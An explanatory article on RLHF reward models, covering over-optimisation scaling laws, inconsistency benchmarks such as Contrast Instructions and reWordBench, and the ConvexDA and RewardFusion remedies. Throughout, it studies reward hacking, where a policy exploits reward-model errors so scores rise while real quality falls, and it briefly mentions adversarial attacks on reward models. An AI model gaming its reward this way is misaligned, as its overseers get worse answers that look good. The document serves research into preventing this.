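# Inconsistent reward models in RLHF, and how far ensembles, information bottlenecks and reward fusion repair them

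## How reward models are trained and over-optimised

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a single score. The language model, called the policy, then learns to produce answers that score highly. The method suits aims that are hard to write down as rules, such as a faithful summary or a helpful tone.

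ChatGPT made RLHF widely known. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of post-training, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF covers style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

The reward model is the weak point of RLHF because its scores only approximate human judgement. The scores are also often inconsistent. They can stay the same when an answer's meaning changes, shift with irrelevant features, or differ between two reward models trained on the same data. Training pushes the policy towards answers that score well, including those the reward model overrates. Past some point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. It is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way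 that the people who set the task would not endorse. Since 2023 researchers have tried to prevent over-optimisation by combining several reward models and by training reward models to discard features unrelated to quality. How well these repairs work depends on how the scores are produced.

### From demonstrations to scores

Most later experiments follow the pattern of two OpenAI papers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT.

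RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 for InstructGPT, and the model learns to imitate those answers. The resulting SFT model is the starting point for the later stages.

Labellers then rank several answers to the same prompt, and every two answers form a preference pair. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so any such dataset contains a good deal of label noise.

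Researchers then build the reward model out of the SFT model. They remove the last layer, which picks the next word, and attach an output that gives one number. To turn two such numbers into a prediction they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

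Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives a probability close to one. The ranking loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label people actually chose:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.8. The gap is 1.2, the predicted probability of the preference is about 0.77, and the loss is about 0.26. If the labeller had chosen the other answer, the same scores would give a loss of about 1.46. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs by raising the scores of preferred answers and lowering those of rejected ones. The size of each adjustment is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, so when the model ranks a pair confidently, a wrong label changes the scores more than a right one.

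### The constant that training leaves free

Only the gap between two scores enters the loss. Add 5 to both scores in the example and they become 7.0 and 5.8; the gap is still 1.2 and the loss is still 0.26. The same holds for any constant C(x) that depends on the prompt x alone, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt:

[r(x, A) + C(x)] − [r(x, B) + C(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The constant can therefore differ from prompt to prompt without affecting training. A score of 3 for an answer about tax law and 1 for a poem does not show that the tax answer is better than the poem. Two reward models that make identical predictions for every pair can also give the same answer quite different scores.

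The usual correction fixes the overall level of the scores but not the differences between prompts. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by one number so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with reference summaries. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, went further because they wanted to combine several reward models, and taking the lowest or median score is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). They added a small penalty on the square of r(x, A) + r(x, B), which pulls the two scores in a pair towards opposite sides of zero. In the example, it favours 0.6 and −0.6, with the gap unchanged. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) instead proposes asking people to compare answers to different prompts, since standard preference datasets lack such comparisons.

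### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the last stage the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes an answer, the reward model scores the whole of it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both subtracted a charge from the score, the KL penalty, for moving away from the SFT model:

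reward = r(x, y) − κ · log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives it, and κ sets the size of the penalty. (The papers write β for κ, but Gao and colleagues use β for something else below.) If the policy is ten times as likely as the SFT model to give an answer, the logarithm is 2.3, and with κ = 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, measured here in nats.

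According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to the penalised objective in its introduction. The best policy multiplies each answer's SFT probability by e^(r/κ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Adding a constant C(x) to the reward multiplies the probability of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels. So the free constant is harmless in principle as long as there is one reward model and all comparisons stay within a prompt.

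Stiennon and colleagues studied over-optimisation by training a range of policies with different values of κ against an early version of their reward model, then asking labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

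### Best-of-n sampling

A reward model can also improve answers with no further training of the policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation, and a simple formula gives the approximate KL distance from the SFT model:

KL ≈ log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the SFT model can be derived by ranking the model's possible answers by score. If u is the share of the model's probability at or below a given answer in this ranking, then u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random answer and has density n·u^(n−1) for the best of n. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. Since log u averages −1/n there, the result is log n − (n − 1)/n. Ten samples give 1.4 nats, a thousand give 5.9 and sixty thousand give 10. Each further nat takes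 nearly three times as many samples.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The approximation is good when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which is usually true of long free-form answers but not of yes-or-no answers.

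### A simulation with a gold model

Tracing the rise and fall of quality in detail with human labels is prohibitively expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score.

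In one of their samples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Scores for single prompts are erratic (at 30,000 samples the gold score for this one had risen again), but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

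Gao and colleagues measured distance from the initial policy as d = √KL and fitted the gain in gold score, R, with two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets the early rise and β the later downward bend. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β, where the curve peaks at a height of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at the peak.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with height β·e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n, or four times the peak KL, and at e times the peak distance for reinforcement learning, or about 7.4 times the peak KL.

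Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The other curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small distances.

Gao and colleagues also suggest what the constants α and β represent. If a proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of any gain in proxy score would be luck. With noise as variable as the gold score, each extra proxy point would bring half a gold point on average. Such noise lowers α but can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall, which β captures, mainly to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data, on which its scores stop tracking quality.

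Larger proxies helped in reinforcement learning, where α hardly changed with proxy size but β shrank steadily as the proxy grew. By the formula above, a smaller β raises the peak and moves it further out. In best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count.

More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. New labels helped more than repeated passes over the same data. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

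A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given KL, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is not a reliable way to compare the amount of optimisation between the two methods.

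The simulation omits label noise, and its gold model cannot capture the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. The models are also small by present standards.

### What later work found about the curves

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the pattern with open models, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. They flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model and these noisy labels, a KL coefficient of 0.2 stopped over-optimisation but markedly lowered the gold score. They mainly studied ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models.

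Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods train the policy directly on preference pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge of summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as KL grew, and with loose KL limits it often peaked within the first quarter of the training data. Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, but a plain quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall in quality looks like a robust finding, though the exact formula for it seems much less certain.

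Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a rule for the height of the peak. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gold score grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained 57.1%. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M), so the square root is not firmly established for small proxies. For the larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fitted better by a statistically significant margin.

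The theory behind the rule assumes that the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so they can support a gain of at most about σ√(2 log 2M). The limit is lower when only some of the answers suit the prompt. A separate argument limits the gain from K nats of KL to σ√(2K). Together, the two limits imply that the KL budget should grow with log M, since a smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

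Under this rule, more labelling brings little benefit, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human labels or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Instead of training a policy, they reweighted a fixed pool of sampled answers.

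## What makes reward scores inconsistent

Over-optimisation depends on errors in the reward model's scores, and researchers use "inconsistency" for several different kinds of error. The question "What are the three primary colours in the additive colour model?" can illustrate them all. The additive model describes mixing light, and the correct answer is red, green and blue. Cyan, magenta and yellow are the primaries of the subtractive model, which describes mixing inks.

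A reward model that gives the right and wrong answers about the same score fails to capture a difference in meaning. If it scores "They're red, green and blue" above the wrong answer but "The additive primaries are red, green and blue" below it, the wording is affecting the score. Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs can also rank the answers in opposite orders. And if two people disagree about which answer is better, the conflict is in the data before training starts.

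A reward model can be inconsistent by ignoring meaning or by reacting to wording. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) treats these as complementary problems, using "sensitivity" for how much scores respond to changes in meaning and "robustness" for how steady they stay under rewording. A reward model that gave every answer a zero would be perfectly robust but completely insensitive. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports a milder case among reward models that score mathematical solutions step by step. Rephrasing a solution hardly changed the average score from either of the two models tested. Deleting the question also hardly changed one model's average score, although wrong numbers lowered it sharply.

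### Contrast Instructions

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, September 2023) reports the first systematic measurement of reward inconsistency. Its test, called Contrast Instructions, uses pairs of prompts that look alike but have different correct answers. The pairs come from four existing preference datasets, which cover questions from the Stack Exchange websites, translation, summaries, and paraphrases of tweets.

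Shen and colleagues used SimCSE to find similar prompts. SimCSE is a model that turns a text into a vector (an embedding) so that similar texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity and equals 1 when the directions are identical. The researchers kept pairs of prompts with a cosine between 0.75 and 0.9. The lower limit keeps the prompts hard to tell apart, and the upper limit is meant to exclude prompts that mean the same thing. Each prompt comes with the answer people preferred, so every test item has two prompts and two answers.

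The colours question is one of their items. Suppose a reward model gives these scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Prompt | "Cyan, magenta and yellow" | "Red, green and blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive primaries? | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Additive primaries? | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Response consistency is the share of items in which a prompt's own answer outscores the other prompt's answer:

r(prompt A, answer A) > r(prompt A, answer B)

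This compares the two scores in each row of the table. The reward model passes in both rows, since 1.2 is more than 0.9 and 1.9 is more than 1.5.

Instruction consistency keeps the answer fixed and changes the prompt:

r(prompt A, answer A) > r(prompt B, answer A)

This compares scores down a column. "Red, green and blue" passes because it scores 1.9 for the right prompt and 0.9 for the wrong one. "Cyan, magenta and yellow" fails because it scores higher for the additive question (1.5) than for the subtractive one (1.2), which it correctly answers.

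Shen and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of the four datasets, starting from LLaMA-7B. Averaged over the datasets, response consistency was 53.6% and instruction consistency was 49.4%, where guessing gives 50%. People reached 82.8% and 81.7%, respectively. A single reward model trained on all four datasets did no better than the separate models.

The human figures are rough because they come from a majority vote of three of the paper's own authors on 100 items. With so few items, the sampling error alone is about four percentage points, but only a far larger error could close a gap of about 30 points. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights to save computing power, so full training might have produced somewhat better reward models.

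Shen and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 75.6% for these reward models on ordinary test pairs from the same datasets, so the usual evaluation did not reveal the problem.

Some of the items have no clear right answer. In one of the paper's examples, both prompts are tweets about EJ Manuel as the first quarterback picked in the 2013 draft, and either paraphrase fits either tweet. Items like this may account for some of the human errors. But an example from the summary data pairs an article about a woman who lost her home in a storm with one about a couple's fertility treatment. These summaries are easy to match to their articles, yet the reward model preferred the right summary only 47.7% of the time on this dataset.

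A likely explanation is that ordinary preference data contain few answers that don't belong to their prompt. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so a reward model can achieve a low loss without learning to check that an answer matches its prompt.

### A loss that never compares prompts

The ranking loss compares answers to the same prompt but never compares prompts, so Shen and colleagues expected instruction consistency to be the lower of the two figures. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so instruction consistency can be low even when the answers to each prompt are ranked correctly. For example, if 5 is added to both scores in the bottom row of the table, both rows are still ranked correctly, but the wrong prompt scores 5.3 points higher in the first column.

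The second column is still right. Whenever both rows are right, at least one column must be too, because the two matching scores add up to more than the two mismatched ones (3.1 against 2.4 in the original table). If the constants differ widely between prompts, exactly one column will be right, so a reward model that always chose the right answer could have a response consistency of 100% and an instruction consistency of about 50%.

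So the 49.4% figure alone does not show that the LLaMA-7B reward models misread their prompts. The 53.6% figure is much stronger evidence of this because the constant cancels within each row.

The constants vary a great deal in practice. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimated how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers with human ratings, the share was between 34% and 64% for six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and about zero for the human ratings. Three of the six models had learned from ratings, using a loss that does penalise scores at the wrong overall level, so the pairwise loss can't be the only cause.

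These differences between prompts can partly reflect real differences in answer quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used HelpSteer, an older dataset in which some prompts did receive better answers than others. They pooled the answers to all prompts and kept the 30% with the highest reward scores. The selected answers had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. When they first subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score, the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

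They then trained small reward models with and without an extra loss term that pulls the average score for each prompt towards the average human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with the extra term selected answers rated 0.12 points higher, but was slightly less accurate at ranking answers to the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%).

Filtering a dataset with a reward model requires scores that are comparable between prompts, but RLHF mostly requires the right order of responses within each prompt. Poor response consistency is therefore the more worrying result for training a policy.

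### Rewording tests of 2025 and 2026

Contrast Instructions changes the meaning and checks that the scores change accordingly. Wu and colleagues instead tested changes that should not affect which answer is better. They altered the prompts and answers in RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs for testing reward models, in 28 ways. Some changes follow templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday variation in writing, such as typing errors and paraphrases (written by Llama-3-70B). A third group is specific to code, mathematics or safety.

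The tests covered ten of the highest-ranked publicly available reward models of December 2024. Seven give a score directly, and three are language models that name the better of two answers. For five of these models, the table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly before and after two of the changes.

| Reward model | Paraphrased text | Swapped answer formats in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
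| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 88 → 80 | 94 → 95 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 85 → 73 | 98 → 91 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91 → 75 | 95 → 73 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 83 → 68 | 91 → 71 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 92 → 82 | 97 → 83 |

Larger reward models were not reliably more consistent. Some irrelevant changes improved accuracy. Adding meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" raised one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71% to 83%. The reward model that did best on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

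The paraphrase results probably overstate the problem somewhat. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of paraphrases by hand, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, cautions that the changes imitating everyday noise may not preserve meaning perfectly. A strong language model might also improve a bad answer while paraphrasing it, so that people would no longer prefer the competing answer. The mathematics result avoids this weakness because only the presentation of the final answer changes.

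Wu and colleagues then tried to train reward models not to depend on wording. They paraphrased the answers in a training set and penalised the squared difference between each answer's score and its paraphrase's score. On RewardBench's difficult conversations, all the changes together lowered accuracy by 16.6 points before this training and by 8.7 points after it. The training also helped with changes quite unlike paraphrasing. Part of the smaller drop came from lower accuracy on the unaltered pairs, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, but accuracy on the altered pairs still rose from 54.1% to 57.7%.

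A more recent test measures sensitivity and robustness together. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers to the same task in different styles, and then a prompt to suit each answer. For example, a definition of armed robbery might be terse and formal for someone who wants the legal wording, or long and casual for a workshop with teenagers. The best answer depends on the prompt, much as in response consistency. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

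Zhou and Li tested 24 set-ups, with models of 7 to 685 billion parameters. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, preferred the matching answer in 70% of pairs. It ranked that answer first among all four 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test differs too much from Contrast Instructions to compare these results directly with the 53.6% from 2023, but it suggests that reward models now take more account of the prompt and still often choose the wrong answer.

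The same reward model put the four answers in exactly the same order under all three wordings in 58% of cases. A single swap counts as a failure, and random orders would match less than 1% of the time. Large general-purpose models did worse when Zhou and Li prompted them to rank all four answers at once. Qwen3-235B chose the matching answer about as often as the best reward model but kept the same order in only 16% of cases.

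Reward models for robots can also be sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score a robot's behaviour against a written instruction, and reports that dedicated reward models withstood rewording much better than general-purpose ones. It also found that some models changed their verdict when the instruction was reworded, even though they were accurate on average.

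RMGAP's prompts and answers are machine-written, though people checked a fifth of the data. Zhou and Li did not test whether reward models with better results produce better policies.

### Noisy labels and easy pairs

Some of the inconsistency comes from label noise, which affects later datasets as well as InstructGPT's. HelpSteer2 averages the ratings of three people, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the reliability of these averages at 0.71 to 0.76, so about a quarter of the variation in them reflects differences between raters, not between answers. One person's rating would have a reliability of only about 0.5, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates the reliability of an average to that of a single rating.

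Random labelling noise mainly shrinks the gaps between reward scores. If labellers pick the better answer 75% of the time across many similar pairs, the ranking loss is lowest when the reward model predicts a 0.75 probability that the better answer is preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1. With perfect labels, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened. The order is still right with noisy labels, but an irrelevant change of wording can reverse a gap of 1.1 more easily than a gap of 4.

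Errors that labellers share do more harm than errors that vary between them. If most labellers favour longer answers regardless of content, collecting more labels reinforces that preference in the reward model.

However, label noise can't explain the result on Contrast Instructions. The same reward models, trained on the same noisy labels, were right on about three quarters of ordinary pairs but close to chance on the contrasting ones. Shen and colleagues point instead to pairs that are too easy. They found rank correlations between reward scores and human quality ratings of 0.46 on the tweet data and 0.36 on the summary data (1 would be perfect agreement). The scores were least reliable for answers of similar quality. Telling a clearly good answer from a clearly bad one is easy, so an evaluation full of such pairs makes the reward model look better than it is.

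Easy pairs also contribute little to training, because a pair that the reward model already ranks confidently and correctly barely changes its scores. If the model can predict the choice with 98% confidence from fluency alone, it learns little about the content from that pair.

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of harder examples by adding contrasting pairs to the training data. Response consistency rose from 53.6% to 64.2%, and instruction consistency from 49.4% to 62.9%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed, from 75.6% to 76.6%. Shen and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the added examples have the same form as the test. Still, the result shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn some of the consistency it doesn't learn from ordinary preference data. The remaining gap to human performance, almost 19 points on both measures, must have other causes.

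### Many scoring rules fit the same data

A preference dataset rarely determines a single way of scoring answers. For example, if the preferred answer is nearly always both more accurate and longer, a reward model that scores accuracy and one that scores length will fit the data about equally well. They disagree only when a short, accurate answer is compared with a long, inaccurate one, and the dataset has hardly any such pairs. Chance details of training, such as the order of the examples, can then influence which rule a reward model learns.

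Modrzejewski and Radzikowski discovered the size of this effect partly by accident, when they lost the weights of two 1.7-billion-parameter reward models and had to retrain them with the recorded settings. The retrained models ranked 15% to 19% of pairs differently from the originals. Ensembles are designed to use such disagreement, but it can't be used to detect errors that all the members share.

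In the example, length is a spurious feature. Wu and colleagues note that human labels are expensive, so preference datasets tend to be small, which makes it easier for a reward model to learn to reward style. Their mathematics results show the effect of another spurious feature, the format of the answer. In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box and the incorrect one puts it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, scores fell for correct solutions and rose for incorrect ones, so some reward models had evidently been rewarding the box.

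*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to look for spurious features inside the reward model. This tool rewrites a model's internal vector as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Inputs altered to reverse the reward model's preference activated a distinctive set of features, a difference that was barely visible in the original vectors. This supports the idea that reward models rely on signals that predict the labels well but are easily disrupted. However, the researchers searched for alterations that had this effect, so the finding may not apply to everyday rewording.

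Deliberate attacks exploit the same weakness. Shen and colleagues attacked reward models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters and found all of them vulnerable, though the larger ones less so.

The training data give a reward model the least guidance on answers unlike any that labellers have compared. Two reward models that agree on all the labelled pairs can therefore differ widely on these answers. A fixed test set may contain few of them, but a policy produces more as it moves away from the SFT model. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in gold score under heavy optimisation to such answers.

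## ConvexDA and RewardFusion (2023)

After measuring reward inconsistency, Shen and colleagues proposed two remedies, ConvexDA and RewardFusion. ConvexDA rewords the answers that a reward model learns from. RewardFusion averages the trained model's scores over similar texts, without changing how the model is trained. Neither method uses the paired prompts of Contrast Instructions, because the researchers did not want to improve the test result by training for the test. They tried both methods on reward models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by present standards.

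### Training on reworded answers

The "DA" in ConvexDA stands for data augmentation, the practice of making new training examples by altering existing ones. ConvexDA treats each preference pair as follows:

1. A program replaces words in both answers with synonyms from a lexical database. It does this five times, which gives five versions of the pair, all with the original label.
2. SimCSE, the embedding model behind Contrast Instructions, turns each answer into a vector of 768 numbers.
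3. Principal component analysis cuts each vector down to two numbers by keeping the two directions in which the vectors differ most.
4. The program finds the convex hull of the resulting points, which is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them.
5. A version at one of the hull's corners replaces the original pair in the training data.

Suppose the preferred answer is "Fix the slow computer by closing unused programs." The five versions might look like this (both the wording and the positions are invented):

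| Version | Reworded answer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Repair the slow computer by closing unused programs" | (0, 0) |
| B | "Fix the sluggish computer by shutting unused programs" | (4, 0) |
| C | "Mend the dull machine by shutting idle programs" | (4, 4) |
| D | "Fix the slow machine by ending unused programs" | (1, 4) |
| E | "Repair the slow machine by closing idle programs" | (2, 2) |

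The rubber band touches A, B, C and D. E lies inside it, halfway between A and C. ConvexDA would therefore replace the original answer with A, B, C or D and train on it together with the matching version of the rejected answer. Shen and colleagues do not specify which of the four to use, or how to represent a pair of answers as a single point.

The word "convex" describes only this choice of training data. ConvexDA trains one reward model and does not combine models in any way.

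Five points in 768 dimensions are normally all corners of their hull, so without the reduction to two dimensions the hull would exclude none of them. Even in two dimensions, unless all five points lie on a line, at least three are corners and the hull excludes at most two.

Shen and colleagues describe the chosen version as the most representative one, which is odd because a corner is an extreme. Training on the corners would make geometric sense if the score were linear in position. E would then score exactly halfway between A and C, and a reward model that scored the corners correctly would also score everything inside them correctly. But ConvexDA trains on only one corner, and there is no reason a reward model's score must be a linear function of two numbers taken from a different model's embedding.

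The experiments don't show whether using the hull to choose a version helps. On the translation data, response consistency was 56.4% without rewording, 60.0% with all five versions added to the training data, and 59.9% with just one, taken from a corner of the hull. Shen and colleagues did not try a version picked at random, which might have done just as well. The choice of paraphrasing model hardly mattered, as three different models gave average results within 0.3 points of one another.

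The saving in computing is also doubtful. Shen and colleagues present ConvexDA as adding no computation to training, but they measured its training time at 1.8 times the standard, compared with 1.89 times when using all five versions. The second figure is hard to understand, because several times as many examples should take several times as long.

Swapping synonyms can change an answer's meaning while its label stays the same. For example, "dull" is a synonym of "slow" in some contexts, but a "dull machine" is not a "slow machine". The method also adds no answers taken from other prompts. It can make a reward model less sensitive to word choice, but it doesn't directly train the model to check that an answer fits its question.

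### Averaging over similar texts

RewardFusion comes into play when the reward model scores a new answer. It joins the prompt and the answer into one text, embeds that text with SimCSE, and searches the reward model's training data for texts with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The reward model scores these neighbours as well. The final score is an average weighted by similarity:

fused score = (s₀r₀ + s₁r₁ + … + sₖrₖ) / (s₀ + s₁ + … + sₖ)

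Here r₀ is the new answer's own score, with a similarity s₀ of 1 to itself, and the other terms belong to its k neighbours. If an answer scores 3.0 and has neighbours scoring 1.0 (similarity 0.96) and 1.5 (similarity 0.98), the result is

(1 × 3.0 + 0.96 × 1.0 + 0.98 × 1.5) / (1 + 0.96 + 0.98) = 5.43 / 2.94 ≈ 1.85

With no neighbours, the score stays at 3.0.

The weighting makes almost no difference, since every weight lies between 0.95 and 1. A plain average of the three scores would be 1.83. The number of neighbours matters much more, because with nine of them the answer's own score counts for only about a tenth of the total.

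RewardFusion forms a convex combination, because the weights are non-negative and sum to one after the division. Unlike an ensemble, which combines several models' scores for the same text, it combines one model's scores for several texts.

Averaging should help when errors depend on the exact wording, because such errors differ between near-identical texts and partly cancel. The neighbours' scores may also be more reliable, since the reward model trained on those texts. Averaging won't remove errors that all the neighbours share. It also won't remove differences between prompts, because a neighbour that answers another prompt adds that prompt's arbitrary constant to the average.

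The method is sensitive to the similarity threshold. These are the results on the translation data:

| Similarity threshold | Response consistency | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no neighbours) | 56.4% | 78.0% |
| 0.95 | 58.4% | 78.1% |
| 0.90 | 57.6% | 77.8% |
| 0.85 | 56.2% | 76.8% |
| 0.75 | 52.2% | 73.0% |

Averaging does more harm than good when the similarity threshold is below 0.9, probably because SimCSE often can't distinguish texts in that range by meaning. Contrast Instructions draws its look-alike prompts from the same range. A low threshold therefore mixes in scores for texts with different meanings.

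A high threshold, on the other hand, leaves many answers without neighbours. The formula suggests that RewardFusion does not correct the scores of the answers most likely to cause over-optimisation, although Shen and colleagues did not test this. The unfamiliar answers that heavy optimisation produces have no neighbours above 0.95, so they keep their original scores, including any errors.

The method could even favour strange answers. A strange answer that scores 2.5 and has no neighbours would lose to the familiar answer above before fusion, but beat it once fusion lowered the familiar answer's score from 3.0 to 1.85. The highest-scoring answers are the most likely to be overrated, so neighbours will tend to lower the scores of familiar ones, but strange ones have no neighbours to lower theirs.

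ConvexDA is similarly limited because swapping synonyms produces texts close to the original answers, so it adds little information about new kinds of answers.

### How much consistency improved

Shen and colleagues gave these averages over their four datasets in the preprint of September 2023, for reward models built on LLaMA-7B:

| Reward model | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Ordinary test pairs |
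|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| ConvexDA | 56.5% | 53.7% | 75.8% |
| RewardFusion | 55.6% | 53.2% | 75.7% |
| Both methods | 57.3% | 54.1% | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuned on contrast examples | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |

The version published at ICLR 2024 has the same consistency figures in its main results, but reports 76.2% accuracy on ordinary pairs for the two methods combined. In both versions, accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed.

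The benefits of the two methods overlap. Separately they added 2.9 and 2.0 points to response consistency, but together they added only 3.7. That makes sense if both mainly reduce the influence of exact wording. The combination added less for reward models of 1.5 to 6 billion parameters, at 1.4 to 2.2 points. On the summary data, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 47.7% to 52.6%, which is still close to guessing.

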